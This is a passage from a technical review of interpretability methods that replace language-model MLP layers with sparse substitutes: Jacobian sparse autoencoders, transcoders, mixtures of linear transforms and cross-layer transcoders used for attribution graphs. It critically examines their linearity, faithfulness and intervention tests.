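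Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% looked like a JumpReLU, and 2% had another shape. The share of straight lines was higher for JSAEs than for ordinary SAEs. When the input feature was lowered by 1, the size of the resulting change in the output feature nearly matched the size of the Jacobian entry for 97.7% of 10 million pairs in layer 15 of Pythia-410M.

These results are good on what the test measures, but they support a weaker claim than "mostly linear" suggests. The three criticisms below are inferences from the test's design and the paper's figures, and do not appear in the paper.

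The test varies one input feature at a time, so it can miss interactions between features. Suppose an output feature is the product of two input features, s₁·s₂. The output is linear in each input feature when the other is fixed, so it would pass the test perfectly. But if we remove both features, the Jacobian entries predict twice the true drop, as they did for the gated neuron g·u. Where s₂ is zero, the Jacobian entry for s₁ is also zero, so the connection from s₁ disappears.

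So the test cannot rule out interactions between features, which are much of what makes an MLP layer hard to interpret. Straight lines are also less surprising than they seem. If 32 features have activations of about 2.5 and roughly perpendicular decoder vectors, the decoded input has a length of about 14, and lowering one feature by 1 moves it by only 7% of that length. Most neurons' activation functions would be nearly linear over such a short distance. A more demanding test would be to change several features together and compare the result with the sum of the individual predictions.

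For the typical pair in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the predicted change in the output feature is about 0.0007. A rule that always predicted no change would also be nearly right for most pairs. The penalty pushes entries towards zero, and a flat line counts as linear, which may partly explain why JSAEs score higher than ordinary SAEs.

The failures matter more than their number suggests. Most cluster where the Jacobian entry is near zero but the output changes a great deal, so the Jacobian misses these connections. A failure rate of 2.3% among 1,024 entries is about 24 per token, or three for every four active output features. That is a serious gap if an output feature depends on about five inputs. The share of large changes that the Jacobian predicted would be a more useful measure.

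Farnik and colleagues trace the cluster to JumpReLU-like curves where the input feature lay just above the jump. The output SAE can produce such jumps by itself. If an output feature is barely among the 32 largest, a tiny change moves it out of the selection and TopK sets it to zero, a jump that the slope doesn't capture.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured the problem for ordinary TopK SAEs on the residual stream before and after a whole transformer block. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active after the block in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the squared change in activations, and those that switched on accounted for about a third. The JSAE test leaves out features that switch on, because it only samples output features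 that were already active.

The two sets of figures are more consistent than they appear. If each of 32 output features has a 2.3% chance of failing, independently of the others, at least one fails in about half of all interventions. Li's SAEs had no Jacobian penalty and the blocks included attention, so the exact rates may not apply to JSAEs.

As a remedy, Li also proposed adding the predicted changes to the scores of all features, active or not, and then applying TopK again. On one pair of SAEs from Pythia-70M, this cut the median error, relative to the size of the true change, from 0.74 to 0.12. But when Li put the predicted features back into the model, the better predictions of feature activations gave worse predictions of the model's preference between verb forms. The decoded change from features switching on or off was larger than the change in the model's actual activations, and the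 SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Some of the jumps are therefore artefacts of TopK, and the MLP layer itself may be smoother than f_s. With a ReLU SAE, which has no fixed number of active features, features crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change. So TopK, which makes the JSAE's Jacobian quick to compute, also makes it less reliable for large changes.

**Variation between tokens.** If f_s were linear in all its inputs together, the connection between two active features would be the same on every token. The paper's statistics show that it isn't. For each pair of features, they give the average absolute entry and the standard deviation of the entry over the tokens on which both features are active. The medians over all pairs are:

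| Model and layer | Average absolute entry | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 | 25% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 | 25% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 38% |

Using means over pairs instead of medians raises the ratios to 30%, 29% and 46%. The ratios are only a rough guide, because a ratio of medians can differ from the median of the ratios. They may also be too low, because the typical pair is active together on only two to six tokens in the sample, too few to show much variation.

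A reader could reasonably describe a connection that varies by a quarter to a half of its size as strong or weak in general, but it still depends on the input. A transcoder's connections are exact dot products of weights, while a JSAE's have to be averaged over text before they can be used to predict connection strengths on a new prompt.

The Jacobian may need to vary between inputs for sparsity to identify the right features. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves a theorem about hidden variables that produce observed ones through an unknown invertible function. Any other model that fits the data equally well, and whose Jacobian is no denser, must have the same pattern of zeros, up to the order of the hidden variables. The proof requires the Jacobian to vary enough between inputs. A linear function fails this condition if any observed variable depends on two hidden ones, for the same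 reason as in the two-by-two layer, where we could make the connections sparser just by changing the features. The theorem doesn't cover JSAEs directly, since a dictionary with far more features than dimensions isn't invertible. But it suggests that if f_s were perfectly linear, we would have less reason to trust that sparsity had found the right features, even though f_s would be easier to interpret.

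### Do JSAEs and transcoders answer the same question?

Farnik and colleagues did not compare JSAEs with transcoders, and argue that no meaningful numerical comparison is possible yet. A transcoder makes the hidden layer sparse, and each of its features indicates that the MLP layer does some computation related to a concept. A JSAE leaves the hidden layer alone and identifies the input features from which a given output feature was computed.

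A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* replied that both methods address the same problem of finding interpretable circuits, and asked to see how their circuits differ. The objection is persuasive, because both methods can be tested on the same question. A transcoder placed between the JSAE's two SAEs connects each input feature to each output feature through the active transcoder features. One can then remove an input feature in the real model, measure the change in each output feature, and check which method predicted it better and with fewer connections. The authors' point about the units still holds, because a transcoder feature can represent an intermediate step for which a JSAE has no feature.

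The same commenter proposed a simpler baseline that matches each output feature with the most similar input feature. This baseline might find pairs like the five printed ones, which have the same concept on both sides, without using a Jacobian. Comparing it with the Jacobian method would show whether the penalty reveals more than concepts passing through the layer.

A transcoder can also match the outputs by the wrong mechanism, whereas a JSAE uses the real layer, so its slopes are correct, but its features may leave out what the layer was using. Any part of x that the input SAE fails to reconstruct still affects the output, but no connection represents it. The penalty could favour dropping a direction with many connections if the loss in reconstruction is small. Farnik says in her post that the graphs may miss important causal connections for reasons like these, and asks how anyone could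 tell whether a sparse graph is the true one.

### Tests and extensions by others

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested JSAEs by removing connections. They ranked the connections between two SAEs by integrated gradients and kept only the strongest n. For each output feature, they set all the input features without a remaining connection to zero and ran the MLP layer again. They passed the resulting output features to the rest of the model and measured the KL divergence from its original predictions. The score is the area under the curve of KL divergence against n, so a low score means that few connections suffice. Because this test removes many features at once, it also detects interactions that the one-at-a-time linearity test would miss.

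Their model, which they had trained on Shakespeare, was tiny, with four layers and 216,000 parameters. JSAEs did better than ordinary TopK SAEs in the second layer, by 24.5%, and in the third, by 9.6%, but did 14% worse in the last. In the first layer the JSAE's score was several times worse, which Fillingham and colleagues attributed to a poorly tuned λ, but the scores there were so low that this hardly affected the total. Summed over the layers, JSAEs were 8.5% better. This gain is modest given how sharply JSAEs reduce the number of large Jacobian entries, which suggests that a small slope does not make a connection dispensable. A larger model might give a different result, but the paper's follow-up on GPT-2 Small covered only ordinary SAEs and the paper's own design, in which later layers reuse the features of earlier ones.

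Fillingham and colleagues also extended the Jacobian formula to the whole MLP block, including the residual path around the layer and the normalisation before it:

J_active = E_y (I + W₂ diag(φ′(z)) W₁ diag(h′(x))) D_x

The identity matrix I represents the residual path, and h represents the normalisation. Standard layer normalisation makes each entry of the vector depend on all the others, which would require a large intermediate matrix in place of diag(h′(x)). The model was therefore retrained with layer normalisation replaced by a function that acts on each entry separately. The paper reports that JSAEs cannot be trained effectively across whole transformer blocks, so the method doesn't yet extend to circuits that include attention.

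Farnik and colleagues worked on models with at most 410 million parameters and on one MLP layer at a time. All of those layers were ungated, while most recent models use gated ones. They expect the method to extend to gated layers fairly easily, and the formula does, since it only requires putting the gated layer's Jacobian between E_y and D_x. It is much less certain that the connections would still be sparse. A commenter on the forum post pointed to evidence in *Gemma Scope* that transcoders work less well on gated models, and suspected that neither transcoders nor Jacobian sparse autoencoders can find a sparse map there. The linearity result may also fail. When one input feature drives the gate and another drives the linear projection, the neuron roughly multiplies them (s₁·s₂), and a test that varies one feature at a time would miss this. When the same feature drives both, the neuron's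 output grows roughly with the square of that feature, and even the one-at-a-time test should show a curve.

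## Mixtures of linear maps: substitutes whose units are matrices

The units in a mixture of linear maps can multiply one function of the input by another, as gated neurons do and transcoder features cannot. A sparse gate selects a few units on each token, and each selected unit multiplies the input by its own matrix and adds the result to the output. A transcoder feature, by contrast, always adds the same vector at varying strength. A skip transcoder also contains a matrix but applies it to every token, whereas a mixture contains many matrices and applies each one only where its gate is open.

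### One unit for a whole relation

Suppose the residual stream represents France, Japan and Kenya by perpendicular vectors c₁, c₂ and c₃ of length 1, and their capitals by p₁, p₂ and p₃. A transcoder needs three features to get from countries to capitals, one for each pair. A single matrix can do the same work:

M = p₁c₁ᵀ + p₂c₂ᵀ + p₃c₃ᵀ

Mc₁ is p₁, because c₁ has a zero dot product with the other two countries. If the gate for M opens whenever the text requires a capital, this one unit represents the relation "capital of".

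On a prompt about France, both substitutes have one active unit. The transcoder's Jacobian then has rank 1, by the bound from the section on transcoders, while M has rank 3. If we replace France with Japan in the input, M returns Tokyo without any other unit switching on. When several units are active, the rank can be as high as the sum of the ranks of their matrices. Ten active units of rank 64 allow a rank of up to 640, compared with 10 for ten transcoder features.

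A matrix can replace more transcoder features when the concepts are arranged regularly. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives modular addition as an example. If the ten digits lie evenly around a circle, adding 3 modulo 10 is a rotation by 108 degrees, and one rank-2 matrix performs it for every digit. Ten rotations cover all the sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders instead use lookup features for single sums such as 6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10), and there are 100 such sums.

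The architecture of a transcoder does not force it to use a lookup table. It could compute the rotation by 108 degrees with four ReLU features, one for each side of two directions, if a strong negative input kept them off whenever the number to be added is not 3. When the number is 3, two of the four would usually be active. The lookup table needs ten features but activates only one at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours it. In general, a transcoder can imitate a rank-r matrix that has an on/off gate by using 2r features, about r of which are active when the gate is on. Using the matrix itself as a unit therefore reduces the number of active units by a factor of about r, but reduces the number of parameters by a factor of only about 2.

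### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Lindsey and his co-authors at Anthropic call their version a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. Like a transcoder, it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The vector eₜ and the threshold bₜ form the gate of transform t, and φ is its activation function. Vₜ compresses the input to r numbers and Uₜ expands them back to d numbers, where d is the width of the residual stream. The matrix UₜVₜ therefore has rank at most r, and storing it takes about 2rd numbers instead of d².

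The sparsity penalty applies to

‖UₜVₜ‖ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ)

with the same norm as in the definition of Jacobian alignment. Including it closes the rescaling loophole that transcoder training closes by limiting the length of the decoder vectors.

A rank-1 transform with a ReLU gate is equivalent to one neuron of a ReLU-gated MLP layer, apart from the threshold. UₜVₜx is then a fixed output vector times a dot product, and the gate multiplies the result. A MOLT therefore resembles a gated MLP layer in which each neuron applies a whole matrix and few neurons are active at once. This may make it suit modern gated layers better than a transcoder does, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the two on gated and plain models.

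If we hold the gates fixed, a MOLT is linear in x. The gates also depend on x, however, so its Jacobian has a second term. With sₜ = eₜ·x − bₜ and I for the identity matrix,

J(x) = Σₜ UₜVₜ (φ(sₜ) I + φ′(sₜ) x eₜᵀ)

The second term accounts for how a change in the input opens or closes the gate. It does not raise the bound on the rank, because its contribution also passes through Uₜ.

### The comparison with transcoders

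Lindsey and colleagues trained both kinds of substitute on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. This mix did better than transforms of a single rank with the same total number of parameters. Each set of 31 transforms has about as many parameters as 2,600 transcoder features.

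Lindsey and colleagues matched MOLTs and transcoders in parameter count and increased the number of training steps in proportion to size, so doubling the size quadrupled the compute. The largest transcoders had about 10 million features. At the same L0, the smallest MOLTs had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The transcoders also improved less and less as they grew, though the researchers say poor tuning could explain this.

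The factor of 1,024 is less impressive than it looks, because L0 counts a matrix as one unit. The transforms have an average rank of about 83, and those of higher rank tend to be active more often. Ten active transforms therefore use at least as many parameters as about 800 active transcoder features. A transcoder with 800 active features would presumably also reconstruct the layer far better than one with ten. The result shows that MOLTs need fewer active units for a given error, but not that they describe the layer more simply. Comparing MOLTs and transcoders at equal numbers of active parameters would better test whether they do.

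The same post appears to be the first to compare substitutes by Jacobian alignment. Lindsey and colleagues computed it on a smaller, 18-layer research model, not on Haiku. At the same L0, MOLTs had substantially higher alignment than transcoders. Alignment fell as transcoders got larger but stayed more stable for MOLTs. Shabalin and Piotrowski later adopted the measure and found an alignment of about 0.3 for a transcoder on Gemma 3 4B.

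Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher rank that a MOLT's Jacobian can reach at the same L0. This is plausible, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If rank fully explains the difference, MOLTs score higher because they have more active parameters, as in the comparison of errors. Dividing each score by the best alignment possible at the rank of the substitute's Jacobian would help distinguish a better mechanism from greater capacity. If Olah is right that a good substitute should ignore the small components of the layer's Jacobian, a substitute with enough rank to copy them gains alignment without explaining more.

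The drop in alignment as transcoders get larger is harder to attribute to rank, because L0 was the same. It is consistent with larger transcoders memorising narrower cases. A lookup feature for one sum gives the right answer for that sum but, like the memorised point p in the first section, responds wrongly when one of the numbers changes. The measurements don't establish this cause, but they are evidence against the idea that a large enough transcoder would become faithful.

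Lindsey and colleagues published these results as a preliminary update on a method still in development. They warned that many of the results were incomplete and said that more work was needed before anyone could call MOLTs strictly preferable to transcoders.

### What a transform does

To understand a transform, we have to know when it is active and what its matrix does. Finding out when it is active is no harder than for a transcoder feature. Lindsey and colleagues looked at text that activates each transform and found token-level conditions in early layers and more abstract ones in later layers. One high-rank transform was active on full stops, and another on Spanish text.

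The second part was much harder. They trained SAEs on the residual stream before and after the MOLT and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connects most strongly. For an input feature with decoder vector dⱼ and an output feature with encoder vector eᵢ, the strength of the connection through transform t is

eᵢᵀUₜVₜdⱼ

These lists were difficult to interpret, probably because the weights, like those of transcoders, contain many connections that play no part when the model processes real text.

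Circuits computed on single prompts worked better. Their nodes are SAE features, and each edge is labelled with the transforms that contributed to it, much as an edge through attention can be labelled with an attention head. Lindsey and colleagues report some transforms with interpretable functions, but many edges were labelled with transforms that select for common words such as "is" or "Assistant", which explains little.

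In another case, a "France" feature fed a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform. This is close to the example of countries and capitals, except that the gate selects the country instead of the relation. If we changed the prompt from France to Japan, a "capital of" transform would stay active and supply Tokyo. A transform active only on France would switch off, as an ordinary lookup feature would, and some other unit would have to supply Tokyo. Swapping inputs would be a simple test of whether a trained transform represents a relation, and more informative than reading the text on which the gate opens.

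Lindsey and colleagues also suggest a use for transforms that they have not yet tried. An SAE leaves part of the residual stream unexplained, perhaps because some concepts are too rare to get their own features. This remainder could be written as a sum of terms, each combining a feature from the previous layer with a transform. A rare concept might then appear as a common transform applied to a common feature. If this worked, a mixture could describe more concepts than any dictionary could include.

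### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) developed a similar design at about the same time in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. Their Mixture of Decoders (MxD) gives every unit, which they call an expert, a full-rank matrix. Storing 86,000 of these matrices separately for a single layer of Llama 3.2 3B would take 2.16 trillion parameters, several hundred times as many as the whole model has.

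An MxD first computes a dense hidden layer h = φ(Ex), with as many units as the original MLP layer has neurons. Its output is

MxD(x) = Σₙ aₙWₙh

where a = TopK(Gx) holds the strengths of the selected experts. To save parameters, all the experts share one matrix D, and each has a vector cₙ that rescales the rows of D:

Wₙ = diag(cₙ) D

In tensor algebra terms, this factorises the three-dimensional array of all the expert matrices. An expert now needs only as many parameters as a transcoder feature, with one vector for the gate and one for the output. The complete layer for Llama has 604 million parameters.

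If no entry of cₙ is zero, the expert's matrix has the same rank as D, because diag(cₙ) is invertible and multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes the rank. For example, if D has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and cₙ = (2, −1), the expert's matrix has rows (2, 4) and (−3, −4), and both matrices have rank 2. So if D has the same rank as the original layer's output matrix, every expert does too. In trained MxDs, the average rank of the experts was 99% of the maximum.

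Full rank does not make the experts very different from each other, though. Because they all use D, the sum simplifies to

MxD(x) = (Σₙ aₙcₙ) ⊙ (Dh)

The layer computes Dh once, and the selected experts together only rescale its entries. Each output entry is therefore the same combination of hidden units in every expert, up to a factor. Unlike two MOLT transforms, two experts cannot have independent matrices for "capital of" and "language of". Lindsey and colleagues suspected that their own low-rank transforms have narrower, more interpretable roles than full-rank ones would, but had not tested this.

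The more serious limitation for reading connections is that an MxD transform acts on the hidden layer h rather than the input x, and h consists of thousands of nonlinear units that are active on every token. Fixing the gates therefore leaves an MLP about as hard to read as the original, rather than the linear map from input to output that remains in a MOLT.

### How well MxDs perform

Oldfield and colleagues trained MxDs, transcoders and skip transcoders on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used 480 million tokens of web text, gave every method the same TopK gate, and varied K, the number of active units. They chose the number of experts so that MxDs had as many parameters as transcoders. The skip transcoders had slightly more because of their extra matrix.

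MxDs preserved the model's loss better than both alternatives when each substitute replaced the original layer, at every K and in all four models. The advantage was greatest at small K, where MxDs' reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than that of transcoders. The same pattern held on other layers, tested with four values of K. In a stricter test, GPT-2 and Pythia-410M continued 512 openings of four words each. With an MxD in place, the continuations stayed identical to the original model's for far longer than with the other substitutes.

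Oldfield and colleagues describe this as faithfulness, but they measured reconstruction and replacement. The architecture also makes both easy to achieve without finding any sparse structure. If a single expert were on at constant strength with cₙ = (1, 1, …, 1), the MxD would be an ordinary MLP of the same size as the original. It could copy the layer exactly with K = 1, and we would learn nothing about the layer. The trained MxDs seem to do this in part, since one shared expert supplies a base transformation that the others modify. Oldfield and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets the other experts specialise, and they compare the shared expert to the matrix in a skip transcoder. Early experiments indicate that MxDs can be trained without a shared expert with a small loss of accuracy.

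Another of their experiments suggests that full rank is not the main source of the gain. They replaced the MxD's experts with low-rank ones, using the design from *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), an earlier paper by Oldfield and others, and kept K at 32 and the total parameter count constant. The loss rose noticeably as the rank fell, but even the low-rank versions did far better than transcoders. All the mixtures shared the dense hidden layer. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, cutting the rank of an image model's MLP weights hardly affected its accuracy. The two findings are compatible because a network can keep its accuracy while its layers' outputs change, but a substitute has to match those outputs closely.

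The experts were about as specialised as transcoder features. At K = 32, Oldfield and colleagues looked for single units that predict known properties of a text, such as the topic of a news article or its language. MxDs were competitive with transcoders across 24 such tasks, which test the gates but not the matrices.

In a steering experiment, Oldfield and colleagues strengthened one unit at a time, let the model continue "Let's talk about" ten times, and had two language models rate the continuations for fluency and for how clearly they shared a theme. Across 100 units, MxDs again did about as well as transcoders. The result shows that an expert's output can push the text towards a theme, but a fixed vector can do that too. It gives no evidence that an expert computes different things from different inputs, which is the reason for using a matrix.

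### Linear neurons trained as the model's own layer

A substitute can always differ from the layer it replaces. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, avoided the problem by training language models with a sparse mixture as their MLP layer from the start. The design, called sgatlin for "sparsely gated linear neurons", uses the smallest possible matrices:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ wᵢᵒᵘᵗ (wᵢⁱⁿ · x)

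The sum runs over the neurons that the gate selects. Each neuron is a matrix of rank 1 with no activation function. The layer consists of 16 parallel groups, and the gate selects 8 neurons in each, so the map on a given token has rank 128 at most. Each neuron has a pair of keys, one from each of two short lists, and the gate adds their scores. This reduces the computation needed to choose among many neurons, since two lists of a thousand keys cover a million neurons.

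With the gating weights gᵢ held fixed, the layer is linear. But as long as the same neurons stay selected, each gᵢ is a linear function of x, so a neuron's output is a product of two linear functions, as in a gated MLP layer without its activation function. The layer's nonlinearity therefore comes from the selection and from this product. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, adding an activation function to the neurons raised test perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1 with ReLU, 20.8 with GELU and 20.6 with Swish.

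Schug trained models on web text with four budgets of training compute, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. He compared sgatlin with plain and gated MLP layers and with two mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. Schug claims in the paper's summary that sgatlin improves perplexity at equal compute, but describes it in the discussion of the results as competitive at every budget. Either result is notable, because changes that make a model more interpretable usually make it worse. However, sgatlin had many more parameters in total for the same compute, since each token in the largest models used less than 0.1% of the parameters in the sgatlin layers. Schug also warns that equal compute does not mean equal training time, because current hardware is better suited to dense calculations.

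For the interpretability tests, Schug used a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Tokens with similar gating weights often had similar roles. The nearest matches for the name "Max" were other names, and those for "dog" included other animals. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no apparent connection in meaning.

The factual-recall test used noun-adjective pairs that often occur together in the stories, as in "The turtle was slow". Schug ran the model on a prompt such as "The turtle was" and replaced its gating weights with those from a prompt about another noun, so the layers processed the original data with the other noun's matrices. The score is 0 if the model's preference between the two adjectives does not change and 1 if it fully matches the preference on the other prompt.

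The effects were moderate, and stronger when Schug replaced the weights at the noun than at the last token. Among single layers, replacing the weights in the second had the largest effect, but replacing them in all four together had a much larger one. Schug concludes that the model retrieves such facts when it processes the noun, and suggests that the word embeddings may hold part of them. The choice of matrices affects the prediction, but the other noun's gating weights may also carry information about which noun it is, which later layers could use to find the adjective. The test doesn't separate these two possibilities. It also changes all the gating weights of a layer at once, so it doesn't identify what any single neuron contributes.

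The mixture is the model's own layer, so we know it computes what the model computes without checking Jacobian alignment. This advantage requires training a model with such layers, so it doesn't help with existing models. The evidence that the layers are readable comes from one very small model.

### The price of a matrix

A transcoder feature has one input direction and one output direction, and a person can try to label each. A transform of rank 512 has 512 of each. Nor can one simply label the columns of Uₜ, because the factors are not unique. For any invertible r × r matrix A,

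UₜVₜ = (UₜA)(A⁻¹Vₜ)

and the two versions compute exactly the same thing with different columns. The singular value decomposition picks out one standard set of directions, but nothing guarantees that those directions match concepts.

Connections between units are also more complicated. The direct connection between two transcoder features in different layers is a single dot product, but between a transform s and a later transform t it is the matrix VₜUₛ, which has 262,144 entries if both have rank 512. If SAE features are the nodes instead, each connection is a single number again, with one for each combination of input feature, transform and output feature. With 32 active features on each side and ten active transforms, there are 10,240 numbers per token, ten times as many as the connections between two SAEs in the previous section.

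Each of these numbers is input-invariant, but their combined effect is not. The contribution of input feature j to output feature i, with the gates held fixed, is

zⱼ Σₜ φ(sₜ) (eᵢᵀUₜVₜdⱼ)

where zⱼ is the activation of feature j. Suppose one transform is active and the number in brackets is 0.4. With zⱼ = 3, the contribution is 0.6 when the gate is at 0.5 and 2.4 when it is at 2. If a second transform with a bracket of −0.4 is equally active, the contribution is zero. The connection between the same two features can therefore grow, vanish or change sign from one prompt to the next. A transcoder also allows this for routes that pass through its features, but there each step along the route has a fixed strength and a label at both ends.

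Holding the gates fixed also leaves out part of an input feature's effect. In the France example, the France feature may both open the gate and supply the vector that the matrix transforms. The formula includes only the second role, so removing the feature could have a much larger effect than its calculated contribution. A complete graph would need further edges from features to gates, and Lindsey and colleagues already find graphs with transforms more unwieldy than graphs made from transcoders.

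## Circuits traced through transcoders: error terms and interventions

Ge and colleagues removed the transcoders' errors before reading a circuit. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, keep the errors as separate nodes in an attribution graph. The graph shows how much each input token, active feature and error contributed to the predicted token for one prompt. They then change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

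### Features that write to several layers

The team at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in a small research model with 18 layers. Instead of a separate transcoder for each layer, they trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

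ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. The research model has 17 MLP layers, so a feature that reads at the third layer has one encoder vector and 15 decoder vectors.

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus the penalty

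λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where dᵢ joins all the decoder vectors of feature i into one long vector and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, this penalty, like SCAD, should shrink large values less than an L1 penalty does.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) write to several layers because transformers often repeat the same information in layer after layer, so a graph built from per-layer transcoders contains long chains of nearly identical features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path of length 7 consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replaced them all, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

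The shorter CLT graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other in later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, if it also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful. Some critics argue that CLT training favours false circuits. This claim is easiest to check in models whose true mechanism is known.

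### Running the model without error terms

The largest CLT for the research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the research model with its largest CLT and ran the result without any correction. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They restricted the test to tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. CLTs did better in this test than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features.

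The substitute disagrees with the original model on half of these tokens, which is too often for it to stand in for the model, even though these tokens are harder. They disagree partly because errors compound from layer to layer, as they did when Salfati replaced several blocks with linear maps.

### The local replacement model

To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which corrects these errors on that prompt only:

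1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the divisors in its normalisation steps and its MLP outputs.
2. Put the CLT in place of the MLP layers.
3. At every layer and token position, add the error term ε = y − ŷ, the difference between the recorded MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.
4. Hold the error terms, attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed at their recorded values.

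The activation functions of the CLT features are now the only nonlinear steps left. Between one feature and the next, everything is a sum or a multiplication by a fixed matrix, so the input to the activation function of feature t is

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ w_{s→t}

apart from any constants. The sum runs over all earlier nodes s. For a feature, aₛ is its activation. The weight w_{s→t} adds up every linear route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, through the residual stream and through attention heads. The part that avoids attention contains the same input-invariant factor as in an ordinary transcoder, with several decoder vectors added together. An error or a token embedding contributes the inner product of its vector, carried along the same routes, with the encoder vector of t.

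Each term aₛ w_{s→t} is one edge of the attribution graph. Suppose feature t receives 2.0 from one feature, −0.5 from another, 1.0 from a token embedding and 0.9 from error terms. These edges add up to its full input of 3.4. However, the graph does not show what produced the 0.9, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly because ε is defined as y − ŷ, and ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y for any ŷ. A CLT with random weights would therefore match just as well. So would one whose features never activate, since the error terms would then supply every MLP output.

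Differences in mechanism between a layer and its transcoder affect the output only when the input changes and the error terms stay fixed. For example, a layer might compute |x| while a poor transcoder computes 0.5·ReLU(x). At x = 2 the transcoder returns 1 and the error term adds 1, so the total matches the layer's output of 2. If x falls to 1, the layer returns 1 but the local replacement model returns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

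The local replacement model matches the original model at one point, but may not match its slope there. In the example, the slope at x = 2 is 1 for the layer and 0.5 for the substitute, so the substitute gives the wrong answer after even a very small change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges further away. This comparison overstates the replacement model's accuracy, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope.

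### Pruning the graph and scoring its errors

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on each other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers routes of two steps, A³ routes of three steps, and so on. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This removes roughly nine nodes in ten, but hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers group similar features by hand before they describe a circuit.

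Two scores measure how much of a graph its error nodes account for. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and token embeddings instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. In the example above, the absolute values of the edges add up to 4.4, of which 3.5 does not come from errors, so feature t is 80% complete. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens instead of to error nodes.

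For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the scores were:

| Substitute | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for a single example. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged both scores over 260 prompts and found that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the largest improvement.

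The CLT's much higher replacement score in the table does not necessarily mean that its features are more accurate. If every node is 80% complete, 0.8² = 64% of the influence along a two-step path is free of errors, compared with only 0.8⁴ = 41% along a four-step path. The CLT's shorter paths alone could therefore produce most of the gap. Neither score tests whether the edges between features are right. A feature that memorised this prompt would leave no error and could raise both scores.

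### Interventions in the original model

To test the edges, the researchers change a feature's activation, convert this into a change in MLP outputs, and apply it to the original model. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so they must choose a range of layers in which to apply the change. Within that range they fix the MLP outputs in advance, since adding the feature's vectors one layer at a time could count its effect twice. The model's own MLP layers compute everything after the range, with attention patterns still fixed.

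In one of their cases, Haiku adds 36 and 59, and the graph contains one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a last digit of 6, the features on the last-digit path weakened, those for the size of the answer stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph's separation of these paths. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would explain the 8, but the same rule doesn't explain what happened when they reversed the features for a last digit of 9. The model then answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

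These case studies are a lenient test. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and, for each group, reported the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that a direct edge is almost certain to pass. The intervention adds the feature's decoder vectors, which reach the next feature through the same fixed linear routes that gave the edge its weight. The intervention therefore mainly tests whether the change then spreads to further features and to the output as the graph predicts.

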